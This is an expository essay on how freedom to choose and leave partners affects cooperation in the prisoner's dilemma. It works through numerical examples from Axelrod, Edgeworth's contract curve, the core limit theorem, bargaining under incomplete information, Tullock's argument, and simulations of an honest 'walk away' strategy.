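# How a choice of partners changes the prisoner's dilemma, and what it means for cooperation among many agents

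## The two-person dilemma and the assumption of a fixed partner

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have used it since the 1950s as the standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties such as traders, rival firms or governments setting tariffs. Most of their work treats the pairing as fixed. In practice, people often choose whom to deal with and drop partners who treat them badly. This freedom is usually called partner choice, and its effect on cooperation is hard to guess in advance because it lets honest traders get away from cheats, but also lets cheats avoid customers they have angered.

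Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute interested in game theory because of nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, police hold two bank robbers in separate cells and a prosecutor makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for a minor firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other robber,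 not the police) and confessing "defecting".

The same structure appears in an ordinary swap. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Whatever Rose does with her cap, Bill does better by keeping his, and the same is true for Rose. So neither gives up a cap, though both would prefer a swap to no trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any market for mutually useful trade must overcome or avoid the dilemma.

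### A single round

Two traders in different towns agree to exchange parcels. On the same day, each posts either the promised goods (cooperates) or a box of rubbish (defects), and neither can see what the other sent until the parcels arrive. In each cell below, the row trader's payoff comes first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

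T, the temptation, is the 4 points a trader gets by cheating an honest partner. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 2. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 0. S, the sucker's payoff, is the −1 an honest trader gets when the partner cheats. Axelrod (1984) used 5, 3, 1 and 0 in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, an influential book on the repeated game. Subtracting one point from each doesn't change the choice, because only the differences between payoffs matter, and it sets the payoff for mutual cheating to zero, which keeps the algebra short.

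If the partner sends sound goods, a trader gets 4 points for sending rubbish in return and 2 for being honest. If the partner sends rubbish, the trader loses a point by being honest and gets 0 by cheating. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it scores higher whatever the partner does. Both traders reason this way, so both cheat and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had been honest.

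Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this result. Axelrod also requires that R exceed the average of T and S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other. Here, taking turns would earn each trader an average of 1.5 points a round, less than the 2 from steady honesty. Talking beforehand would not help, because no court would enforce a promise to send sound goods, and the payoffs on posting day would be the same.

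### Repeated play between two players who cannot leave

Traders who expect to deal again have something to lose by cheating, but repetition alone is not enough to keep them honest. If both know that they will exchange exactly ten parcels, neither has a reason to be honest on the tenth, since nothing follows it. Both can foresee that they will cheat on the tenth whatever happens on the ninth, so they have no reason to be honest on the ninth either, and so on back to the first. Real players seldom follow this logic all the way. In long games of known length, they behave much as they do in games without a set end, except in the last few rounds. The argument also depends on a known final round, which most business relationships lack.

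How much future payoffs deter a trader from defecting then depends on two quantities. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a point next month is worth nine-tenths of a point today. The break-up rate, β, is the chance per period that the partnership ends for reasons outside the players' control, such as a bankruptcy or a move abroad. Axelrod combined impatience and the risk of parting into a single weight, w. In this notation, w = δ(1 − β), because next period's payoff is weighted by δ and arrives only with probability 1 − β.

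The simplest way to make future rounds influence a partner's current choice is to cooperate until the partner defects once, and then always defect. Axelrod called this strategy permanent retaliation, but economists usually call it "grim trigger". The standard reference is Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). A supergame is a game that the same players repeat.

Suppose both traders follow the strategy, and write V for the value of an honest partnership at the start of any period. It consists of this period's R plus the same value again next period, weighted by δ(1 − β):

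V = R + δ(1 − β)V, so V = R / (1 − δ(1 − β)).

A trader who cheats collects T at once. From then on the partner sends only rubbish, the best reply to rubbish is rubbish, and every later period brings P, which is 0. Cheating is therefore worth T and nothing more. Honesty pays as long as

R / (1 − δ(1 − β)) ≥ T,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T(1 − β)).

*Cooperation, Competition, and Welfare in a Matching Market* (Bester and Sákovics, 2022) uses this condition as its benchmark for two players who cannot find another partner.

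With T = 4, R = 2 and a break-up rate of 0.1, the threshold discount factor is 2/3.6, or about 0.56. A trader with a discount factor of 0.9 values the honest partnership at about 10.5 points and a single act of cheating at 4, so honesty is the better choice. At δ = 0.5 the partnership is worth about 3.6, so cheating is better. Traders need to be more patient when the partnership is more likely to end. The threshold rises to 0.71 at a break-up rate of 0.3, and at a rate of 0.5 no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

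A threat works only if the player would carry it out. These traders would, because a trader who expects nothing but rubbish loses a point every time he sends sound goods, so neither side gains by ending the retaliation alone. Friedman's result was much more general than the parcel example. As Fudenberg and Maskin summarize it, repetition can support any outcome that improves on an equilibrium of the single round. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

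The figure of 0.56 is the lowest discount factor at which any strategy can sustain cooperation. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod 2000) explains that grim trigger can do so in less favorable conditions than any other strategy because it punishes hardest. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, needs a higher discount factor. It forgives after one round of punishment, so an opponent might profit by cheating every other round. To prevent that, w must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two-thirds with these payoffs. At a break-up rate of 0.1, that requires a discount factor of about 0.74.

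Grim trigger, the harshest strategy, did badly in practice. Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated dilemma against one another. Tit for tat won both, while grim trigger came 7th of 14 entries in one and 52nd of 62 in the other. Some of the opposing programs cheated occasionally to test whether they would be punished, and grim trigger responded by locking both sides into mutual defection for the rest of the game. The same would happen if it mistook an honest move for a dishonest one. Patience doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Cooperation is possible above the threshold, but two traders who each expect the other to cheat will both keep cheating at any value of δ.

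### What the fixed pair rules out

The robbers in Tucker's story did not choose each other as opponents, and neither can decline to play or switch to a more reliable accomplice. Axelrod explicitly kept these restrictions in the repeated game, where players cannot "run away from the interaction". They also cannot make binding commitments, change each other's payoffs, or learn about each other by watching how the other treats third parties. When he reviewed later work in 2000, he classed reputation and exit among the extensions of the standard game. Bester and Sákovics argue that the familiar result for the repeated game comes from studying the dilemma in isolation, and that it weakens considerably when a player can leave for a new partner who knows nothing of the past.

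In a single round, being able to cancel a deal does little to help two strangers cooperate. Suppose either trader can cancel the exchange, and both then earn 1 point elsewhere, which is more than they get if both cheat and less than if both are honest. Defection is no longer dominant, because canceling is better against a partner who cheats. But a trader who sends rubbish to an honest partner still earns 4 points, so a partner who foresees this cancels, and both end with 1 point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational player takes part in such an optional prisoner's dilemma only if she expects the other to cooperate. Two strangers who meet once have little reason to expect that.

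The 1 point in this example is the value of an outside option, meaning what a party can expect if it leaves its present partner. The option may be another trader, a different line of business or simply going without. The fixed-partner calculation leaves it out, so an injured trader can punish only by staying and cheating back. Adding a right to walk away would not by itself change the threshold of 0.56, because leaving for nothing is worth 0, the same as perpetual mutual cheating, and the cheat faces the same loss either way. If the parties have better prospects elsewhere, a cheat loses less when the partnership ends, and an honest trader has less reason to put up with cheating.

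At the opposite extreme is what economists call a bilateral monopoly, in which one buyer faces one seller and neither has anyone else to deal with. A firm that makes a part for one customer's machine and a customer who can get the part nowhere else come close to this. The two traders in the repeated parcel game also come close, since each is the other's only source of gain.

### Three problems that go by the name of cooperation

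"Cooperation" covers at least three problems: keeping a promise, contributing to something that many people share, and dividing a gain. Having other partners to choose from may ease one of these problems without affecting another.

Like the parcel game, a much older example from the philosopher David Hume is about keeping a promise. Two neighboring farmers have grain that ripens a day apart, and both would profit by helping each other. But the farmer who helps today has to trust a neighbor who, once his own harvest is in, has no reason to return the favor tomorrow. So he doesn't help, neither does his neighbor, and both lose their crops. The dilemma remains even though the farmers act in turn, because the first can work out what the second will do. A buyer who has paid for a car and is waiting for the title is in the same position as a farmer who has helped first. The economist Gordon Tullock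 had such two-person dealings in mind when he argued in 1985 that freedom to choose partners dissolves the dilemma. Having more possible partners can help or hurt cooperation in these dealings, because a farmer who breaks his word can look for another neighbor, just as the one he cheated can.

In the public goods game, each member of a group may pay into a common pot, which is multiplied and then shared equally among everyone. Suppose ten villagers can each put in 10 dollars and the pot then triples. Each villager gets back only 3 dollars from her own 10. If all ten pay, each comes out 20 dollars ahead, but if one holds back while the other nine pay, she gains 27. Axelrod, drawing on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, notes several differences from the two-person game: the harm from one defection is spread over many people, the defector may stay anonymous, and no single member controls what another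 earns. Retaliation is therefore clumsy, since a villager who stops paying to punish one shirker also hurts the other eight. Finding new partners may not help much either when the shared good is something like clean air, because a polluter goes on breathing it no matter who refuses to deal with him.

Dividing a gain is a separate problem, and it can be difficult even where courts enforce every contract. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 100 dollars for a machine and a buyer would pay up to 150. Any price in between leaves both better off, but they disagree over how to split the 50 dollars. If neither has anyone else to deal with, the whole range stays open to bargaining. If a second buyer would pay up to 140 dollars, the seller no longer has to accept less than that, and the range shrinks from 50 dollars to 10.

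## From one buyer and one seller to a large market, 1881 to 1994

In the sale of the machine, a second buyer cut the range of possible prices from 50 dollars to 10. The economist Francis Edgeworth worked out the general form of this effect in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He began with Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, with Crusoe offering wages and Friday offering labor. Some contracts could be changed to benefit both men, perhaps by adding a few hours of work for rather more pay. Under the rest, any change that helps one man hurts the other, and Edgeworth called this set the contract curve. Only part of the curve is acceptable to both. At one end of that part, Friday does no better than he would working for himself, and at the other, Crusoe gains nothing from hiring him. Self-interest leads them to a contract on this part of the curve but does not determine which one.

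Edgeworth then added more traders and let them "recontract", which means dropping a provisional deal for a better one. An auctioneer does this when he drops the last bidder for a higher one. Trading stops when no group of traders can do better by dealing only among themselves.

A small example shows how quickly this narrows the range. A farmer has 100 kilos of grain and a winemaker has 100 liters of wine. Each values a bundle at the square root of its kilos times its liters, so grain without wine is worth nothing. On the contract curve, each holds as many kilos as liters. The farmer might end with 90 kilos and 90 liters and the winemaker with 10 of each, or the reverse.

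Suppose a second farmer and a second winemaker, identical to the first pair, join the market, and the bargain favors the farmers. Each farmer ends up with 70 kilos and 70 liters, and each winemaker with 30 of each. One farmer can do better by trading only with the two winemakers, since the three started with 100 kilos and 200 liters. If he takes 52 kilos and 104 liters, his bundle is worth about 73.5 instead of 70. Each winemaker gets 24 kilos and 48 liters, worth about 33.9 instead of 30. The other farmer, left with only his grain, has to make a better offer.

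| Farmers and winemakers | Least a farmer can end with (kilos and liters) | Most a farmer can end with (kilos and liters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 100 |
| 2 of each | 41.4 | 58.6 |
| 3 of each | 44.9 | 55.1 |
| 10 of each | 48.7 | 51.3 |
| 100 of each | 49.9 | 50.1 |

With n traders on each side, a farmer can end with at most 100/(1 + √((n − 1)/n)), because the group best placed to undercut greedy farmers is n − 1 farmers and all n winemakers. As n grows, the range narrows toward 50, the amount every farmer would get by trading at a fixed price of one liter per kilo.

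### The core and the limit theorem

Edgeworth's argument covered two goods and two kinds of trader, and for nearly eighty years nobody took it further. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1983), Gerard Debreu credits Martin Shubik with reviving it in 1959 by connecting the contract curve with the core, an idea from game theory. An allocation, a complete list of who ends up with what, is in the core if no group of traders can make all its members better off by exchanging only what they brought to market. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, points out that the definition doesn't involve prices and works just as well for two traders as for two million.

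Debreu and Herbert Scarf published the general result in 1963. They considered a fixed number of types of trader, where traders of the same type start with the same goods and have the same tastes, and then added more and more copies of the whole economy. They assumed that every trader starts with some of every good and always wants more, that tastes have no sudden jumps, and that a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either. Under these conditions, an allocation that stays in the core however many copies there are must be a competitive equilibrium, meaning that there is a set of prices at which supply equals demand and no trader can afford anything he would like better. Conversely, every competitive equilibrium is in the core of an economy of any size, which is easier to prove.

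*Core of a replica economy* (Border, 2006) sets out the proof in a few pages. It first shows that traders of the same type must all do equally well. Otherwise, the worst-off member of each type could form a group and each receive their type's average bundle, making anyone who had been getting less better off. The proof then considers every exchange that would make some type of trader better off. If some mixture of these exchanges used up fewer goods than it supplied, a large enough economy would contain a group with the right proportions of each type to carry it out, and the allocation would not be in the core. For an allocation that stays in the core, no such mixture exists, so a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two goods) separates the exchanges people would like from those they can all carry out together. The slope of the line gives the prices. Debreu remembered finding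 the two key ideas with Scarf on the freeway from San Francisco airport in December 1961, one sentence from each of them.

Aumann objected that the theorem needs far more traders of each type than there are types, whereas real traders differ in what they own and what they like. His version replaces the finite number of traders with a continuum, in which each trader is too small to affect the outcome alone. The core and the competitive equilibria then coincide exactly. This version doesn't require the fixed types or the taste for mixtures, and it allows a trader to start with only one good, as the farmers did.

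These theorems describe a limit, so their practical value depends on how large a market must be to come close to it. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1975 that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Debreu proved in the same year that such cases are exceptional, and that the gap normally shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the grain market, the most a farmer can get exceeds 50 by about 12.5/n.

### One seller and two buyers

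The same reasoning gives exact prices when the good cannot be divided. Olga has a restored bicycle that is worth nothing to her, and Ann would pay up to 10 for it. With no other buyers or sellers, they can settle on any price from 0 to 10.

Then Ben turns up, willing to pay 8. As with the machine, the second buyer's limit becomes the lowest possible price, because if Ann and Olga were about to agree on 6, Olga and Ben would both do better by trading at 7. Ann still gets the bicycle, but now she pays between 8 and 10, and Ben buys nothing. If Ben would also pay 10, one of the buyers can outbid any lower price, so the price is exactly 10 and Olga gets the whole gain.

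In all three cases, the bicycle goes to someone who values it at 10, and the total gain is 10. Ben changes only how Ann and Olga divide that gain, by improving Olga's outside option, so he has no effect unless she can reach him and believes he would pay.

Adding more traders does not always have this effect. Suppose a second seller arrives with an identical bicycle, and each of the two buyers would pay up to 10. The price can again be anything from 0 to 10. If both bicycles sell for 9, for example, each seller gains 9 and each buyer gains 1. Any seller and buyer then already gain 10 between them, which is the most they could share by pairing off. The same range holds with a hundred sellers and a hundred buyers, but one extra buyer pushes the price to 10 and one extra seller pushes it to 0.

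Edgeworth had noticed this in the hiring of servants. If each servant can have only one master and each master only one servant, the terms are as unsettled in a large market as between two people, and they depend on what he called "higgling dodges and designing obstinacy". The limit theorem does not cover such cases, because nobody can split a servant's job or a bicycle between several partners. Edgeworth found that the range of possible terms also widens when traders bargain as a bloc, as unions and cartels do. A trader can demand less when the other side can easily replace him, and even in a large market he may be hard to replace.

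### When neither side knows the other's limit

Olga could hold out for 8 because she knew what Ben would pay. A seller usually has to guess, and then bargaining can destroy part of the gain as well as divide it. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, describe a seller who would accept 48 dollars and a buyer who would pay 52. If both knew this, a mediator could propose 50 and they would agree. But suppose the buyer thinks the seller's limit could be anywhere from 25 to 55, and the seller thinks the buyer's could be anywhere from 45 to 75. The buyer may sensibly hold out for less than 50 and the seller for more, and they may fail to trade.

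Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. In their model, a seller has one object and one potential buyer. Each knows his own value for the object and regards the other's as an independent random draw that could fall anywhere in some interval. The two intervals overlap, and both parties care only about their average gain. If either may refuse to take part and no outsider puts in money, no set of rules has an equilibrium in which they trade every time the buyer values the object more.

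The difficulty is that getting both traders to be honest requires outside money. Suppose that, whenever the buyer's stated value is higher than the seller's stated cost, the buyer pays that cost and the seller receives that value. Neither can improve his own price by lying, so both tell the truth. But each now receives the entire gain from the trade, so someone else must pay a subsidy equal to that gain. If cost and value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the gain averages 1/6 and so does the subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no fully efficient scheme with voluntary participation can work with a smaller average subsidy.

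The result assumes that values can fall anywhere in their intervals. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile trade. The result also assumes that the object is worth the same amount of money to a person however rich he is. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this second assumption and found cases in which two parties can trade efficiently.

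### How much one pair loses

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analyzed a procedure in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Suppose again that the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Honest offers are not an equilibrium, because a buyer who bids slightly below v loses only trades that would have earned him almost nothing, and he pays less in all the others.

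To find his best bid p, suppose he expects asks to be spread evenly upward from some lowest ask A. If he raises his bid by a cent, he picks up the trades in which the ask falls within that cent, each worth v − p to him. He also pays half a cent more in every trade he would have made anyway, and the chance of such a trade is proportional to p − A. At the best bid, the two effects cancel:

v − p = (p − A)/2, so p = (2v + A)/3.

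A seller who expects bids to be spread evenly up to some highest bid B chooses her ask s in the same way:

s − c = (B − s)/2, so s = (2c + B)/3.

The lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of 0, so A = B/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so B = (2 + A)/3. Together these give A = 1/4 and B = 3/4, and therefore

p = (2/3)v + 1/12 and s = (2/3)c + 1/4.

Both formulas are linear, so evenly spread values produce evenly spread offers, as each side had assumed. The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

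The difference d = v − c has density 1 − d when it is positive. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. With sealed offers, trade happens only when d is at least 1/4, so the integral runs from 1/4 to 1 and the average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gains. About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

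Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better in this example, though the same procedure can easily yield less. If each side expects the other to offer exactly 1/2 or stay out, each does best to behave the same way, and the average gain falls to 1/8, or 75% of what is possible. A broker who controls the only channel between the two parties would reduce the gain further. To maximize his own profit, he arranges a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. This eliminates half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of the rest.

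### What a larger market recovers

Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied a market in which m buyers and m sellers submit offers and a single price matches the reported supply and demand. Traders still shade their offers, but in any equilibrium they do so by an amount at most of order 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency is at most of order 1/m². Multiplying the number of traders by ten therefore divides the bound on the loss by 100. If the loss fell exactly at this rate from the 16% for a single pair, ten pairs would lose about 0.16%.

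Shading pays only when a trader's own offer helps to set the price. In a large market it rarely does, and a rival's offer is usually close behind, so a buyer who bids much too low loses the trade. The loss from shading falls with the square of the number of traders, m, for two reasons. Shading of order 1/m can prevent only trades whose gain is about that small, and only about one trader in m is close enough to the margin to be affected.

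The spread of values also explains why equal numbers of buyers and sellers don't leave a wide range of possible prices here, although they did for bicycles. When a hundred buyers all have the same limit, none of them is narrowly priced out, but when their limits differ, a slight change in price would nearly always bring somebody into the market.

Gresik and Satterthwaite had earlier shown that the best possible trading rules lose at most a share of order (ln m)/m². Those rules change with the distribution of traders' values, and Gresik and Satterthwaite found it hard to imagine a real institution that worked this way. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams (2002) compared procedures under the conditions least favorable to each. They found that a simpler rule, trading at a single market-clearing price, eliminates the loss as fast as any plausible alternative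 as the market grows.

Adding traders therefore does more when values are hidden than it did in Olga's case, where a rival changed only how a fixed gain was divided. With hidden values, rivals also save trades that a lone buyer and seller would have lost through bluffing. The rates come from a narrow model, though, in which everyone trades a single unit and is indifferent to risk, and traders' values are independent of one another. Gresik and Satterthwaite doubted that any actual market fully fits this description.

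### Delivery and payment taken for granted

In these models, no trader can cheat by failing to deliver. Edgeworth assumed that the amounts exchanged change only by consent and not "by violence". In the core, a group that agrees to swap goods carries out the swap. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a trader may misstate what the object is worth to him and may refuse to take part, but once the rules require a sale, the object changes hands and the buyer pays.

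Switching partners in Edgeworth's market is therefore harmless. The farmer who deserted his fellow farmer broke only a provisional agreement, before anyone had handed over any grain, whereas a cheat in the prisoner's dilemma keeps what the other player handed over. Edgeworth imagined his traders gathered in one place or connected by telephone, so that everyone could hear every offer. They didn't need to know how anyone had behaved in the past, because nobody could cheat.

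Without enforcement, the competition that improves Olga's price can give Ann more reason to cheat. Suppose Olga restores a bicycle every month and delivers it before Ann pays, with no court to collect the debt. If Ann defaults, Olga sells to Ben from then on, and Ann has nowhere else to buy. An honest month is worth 10 minus the price to Ann, while keeping the bicycle without paying is worth 10. Putting these figures for R and T into the condition for cooperation in a fixed pair gives

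δ(1 − β) ≥ price/10.

At a price of 5, Ann pays if she gives next month's payoff a weight of at least 0.5. Ben's offer of 8 raises the required weight to 0.8. If he offers 10, no weight below 1 is enough, because Ann gains nothing from honest dealing and so loses nothing when Olga stops dealing with her. She would then need a reason to pay from outside the bargain, such as a court or the fear that other sellers will hear what she did.

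## Tullock's argument that choosing partners dissolves the dilemma, 1985 to 1992

Gordon Tullock, known for applying economics to politics and law, thought that the fear of losing other partners keeps people honest in ordinary trade. He argued this in "Adam Smith and the Prisoners' Dilemma", a 1985 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

Tullock considered the dilemma artificial. As Charles Rowley summarizes the article in his introduction to Tullock's *Economics without Frontiers* (2006), people in the real world usually choose whom they contract with, based on reputation and their own earlier experience. The robbers in the prison story had no such choice. A trader who cheats therefore risks being turned down by the people he wants to deal with next, as well as retaliation from his victim. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, Tullock says that a trader had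 better cooperate in a broad market with many alternatives, warning that otherwise "you may find you have no one to noncooperate with".

This penalty doesn't require a court or any sacrifice from the other traders, who only have to look after themselves. According to Rowley's summary, Tullock concluded that game theorists underestimate how well people gain from trade even where the prisoner's dilemma seems to apply. He returned to the subject in a four-page paper, *Non-prisoner's dilemma* (1999), whose title echoes his objection that traders are not prisoners.

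Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, credit Tullock with showing that when people can leave an exploitative partner for a better one, everyone has a reason not to cheat and to advertise that they cooperate. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues (1994), in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite him for the idea that people will be reliably cooperative in order to be chosen. A record of reliable dealing is harder to fake than an advertisement.

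### Smith's dealer with twenty contracts a day

Tullock thought that Adam Smith had known all this, and that successful merchants had probably known it long before him. In his lectures at Glasgow in the 1760s, Smith said that a dealer "is afraid of losing his character", meaning his reputation, and so keeps every engagement scrupulously. Someone who makes perhaps 20 contracts in a day cannot gain as much by cheating his neighbors as "the very appearance of a cheat would make him lose". The passage opens *Reputation*, the 1997 collection that reprinted Tullock's article, and Attarian (1998) quotes it in a review of the book.

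With the payoffs of the parcel game, a dealer earns 40 points a day from 20 honest contracts. Cheating on one of them adds 2 points. If his customers hear about it overnight and stay away, he loses 40 points the next day alone.

He could cheat all 20 customers on the same day, but frequent dealing also shortens the wait for the rewards of honesty. If a point next year is worth nine-tenths of a point today, a dealer who makes one contract a year values a future of honest trade at 20 points and a single theft at 4. If he makes one contract a day and is just as patient, honest trade is worth nearly 7,000 points, while a theft is still worth 4. Smith thought ambassadors were less honest than merchants because nations might deal with each other only two or three times in a century, so they could gain more from one fraud than they lost by a bad name. At the same discount rate, a gain 40 years away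 is worth about 1.5% of the same gain today.

Smith's argument is about how often a person deals, while Tullock's is about how many others there are to deal with, and the two don't always go together. A village grocer may make 20 sales a day to the same few families. A souvenir shop in a capital city has far more potential customers but much less reason to be honest, because most of its customers will never come back or meet the next one.

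### What the argument depends on

Tullock's conclusion follows if traders choose their partners, recognize cheats, can replace a bad partner, and expect more from future trade than from one theft. In the parcel game, suppose that everyone hears of every cheat and refuses to deal with him, and that honest traders can always find another partner at once. An honest trader whose partner goes bankrupt simply starts again with someone else, so the break-up rate no longer matters. He earns R every month, while a cheat collects T once and then gets nothing. Honesty pays if

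R / (1 − δ) ≥ T, so δ ≥ (T − R)/T.

With T = 4 and R = 2, the threshold is 0.5 at any break-up rate, compared with 0.56 for the fixed pair at a rate of 0.1. A choice of partners lowers the threshold because an honest trader no longer loses all future gains when a partnership ends. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a break-up rate of 0.1, his expected discounted payoff rises from about 10.5 points to 20. Each parcel still poses the same dilemma, but a trader who cheats gives up more future gains than he would in a fixed pair.

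In practice, not everyone hears. Suppose a cheat approaches one new trader each month, who has heard about him with probability q and, if so, turns him away, so that he earns nothing that month. He cheats everyone who agrees to deal. After the first month, he earns T with probability 1 − q, and honesty pays if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δ(1 − q)T / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δq ≥ (T − R)/T.

With these payoffs, honesty does at least as well as cheating only if the discount factor multiplied by the chance of recognition is at least 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, about 56% of potential partners must have heard about the cheat. If nobody has, he can expect 40 points from always cheating, against 20 from honesty, and cheating remains the better choice however patient he is. Traders cannot count on spotting a cheat for themselves either. Myagkov and Orbell found that their students chose would-be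 defectors as partners more often than would-be cooperators.

This condition depends on the share of traders who have heard about the cheating, not their total number. Tullock's broad market therefore encourages honesty only if the news spreads as far as the cheat can go to find new partners. Ashlock and colleagues point out that defectors may escape punishment in a large population by moving from partner to partner, but risk isolation in a small one.

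A victim who has no alternatives may put up with being cheated. If her partner cheats her one month in four and she stays honest, she averages 1.25 points a month. She would leave for an honest partner, who would bring her 2, but if leaving meant getting nothing, she would do better to stay and be honest as long as her partner cheated less than two-thirds of the time. Ashlock and colleagues had seen something similar in earlier simulations, where players could choose and refuse partners. Honest players quickly found each other, but some predatory players formed long relationships with victims and cheated them as often as they could without being dropped.

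If traders can't refuse a partner, honest traders lose out because of other people's dishonesty even when they know who the cheats are. An honest trader paired with a known cheat can only cheat back, so both earn nothing that month. If one trader in five is a cheat and an outsider pairs them at random, the average honest trader earns 1.6 points a month instead of 2. He also has to send rubbish now and then, and anyone who sees only that may take him for a cheat.

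Even with free choice of partners and perfect information, a theft may be worth more than the trade it puts at risk. If cheating on one large order brings 40 points, while honest trade brings 2 a month, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Splitting the order into small shipments would lower it again. But small shipments and a well-informed market won't keep a trader honest when he is about to retire.

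### Whether honest people leave first

Tullock's argument also requires people to leave partners who cheat them. Leaving could do harm in a group that shares a common benefit, because cooperators have more reason to leave than defectors. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984) derived this prediction in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, a year before Tullock's article. They assumed that everyone wants as much money as possible and that people who leave are no longer affected by what the others in the group do.

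If five of the ten villagers each pay 10 dollars into the common pot, it triples to 150 dollars and everyone receives 15. Those who paid gain 5 dollars each, while the others gain 15. If moving away is worth 8 dollars to each villager, the five who paid should leave and the other five should stay. Each contributor's departure makes the pot smaller, until it is empty when the last one leaves.

In the experiments, however, cooperators left no more often than defectors did, and there was some evidence that defectors were more likely to leave. Cooperators expected more cooperation from their group, which could have made them think they would earn more by staying, but Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons considered this explanation and rejected it. Their data suggested instead that cooperators often stayed when they would have gained by leaving, out of the same ethical concern or regard for the group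 that had presumably led them to cooperate.

This isn't very surprising. The prediction treats people as selfish when they decide whether to leave, but they have already cooperated by paying into the pot, which purely selfish villagers would never have done.

The result is mixed for Tullock's argument. It suggests that a group need not lose its best members when people are free to leave. Ashlock and colleagues mention later experiments by Orbell and Robyn Dawes that suggest the same, in which people inclined to cooperate expected more cooperation from others and so chose to play more games. But if honest people are equally loyal to a partner who cheats them, the cheat keeps his customers and escapes the penalty. They may be less loyal in a two-person deal, because leaving a cheat doesn't let down other cooperators as leaving a group does.

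### An honest program that walks away

Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, used computer programs like those in Axelrod's tournaments to study whether being moral can be rational. They argued that it can if players may leave the game and if morality is understood as a general way of behaving, which is compared with other general ways of behaving rather than judged one choice at a time. Their "moral program" never defects, but it leaves the game when its opponent defects. In their simulation, it succeeded against a variety of other programs, including tit for tat.

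A program that never cheats back can be cheated in every round if it must keep the same partner. When it is free to leave after being cheated, each partner can cheat it only once.

The rule also did well in a simulation by Joyce, Kennison and colleagues (2006), who called it MOTH after their paper's title, *My Way or the Highway*. The simulation used Axelrod's payoffs and set MOTH against seven rivals. Three rivals never left a partner: tit for tat, a program that always cooperated and one that always cheated. Another, "hit and run", cheated once and moved on. The simulation began with ten players of each type, paired at random. After each game, either player could leave, and the computer paired those without partners for the next game, telling them nothing about one another. After a fixed number of games, called a match, each program gained or lost players according to its score, and everyone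 started again with a new partner.

The length of the match mattered most. In short matches, programs that cheated in the first game, such as hit and run, did well. They lost their advantage somewhere between four and ten games, and MOTH thrived in longer matches.

A simpler case shows why. Half of a large population follow MOTH and the other half hit and run, with the parcel payoffs. In the first game, everyone has an even chance of meeting an honest partner. Honest pairs then stay together, so half of the honest traders stop looking for partners. The other half look again, along with all the cheats, so only a third of those looking for the second game are honest. In game n, the honest share of those looking is 1/(n + 1). The average cheat earns 4/(n + 1) in that game, while the average honest trader, counting those already paired, earns (2n − 1)/(n + 1).

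| Game | Honest share of those looking for a partner | Honest trader's average total so far | Cheat's average total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4.15 | 5.13 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5.65 | 5.80 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 7.22 | 6.37 |

The honest traders are behind after five games and ahead after six. The cheats end up with few people to cheat, much as Tullock warned, because most of the honest traders already have partners, not because anyone has heard about the cheats.

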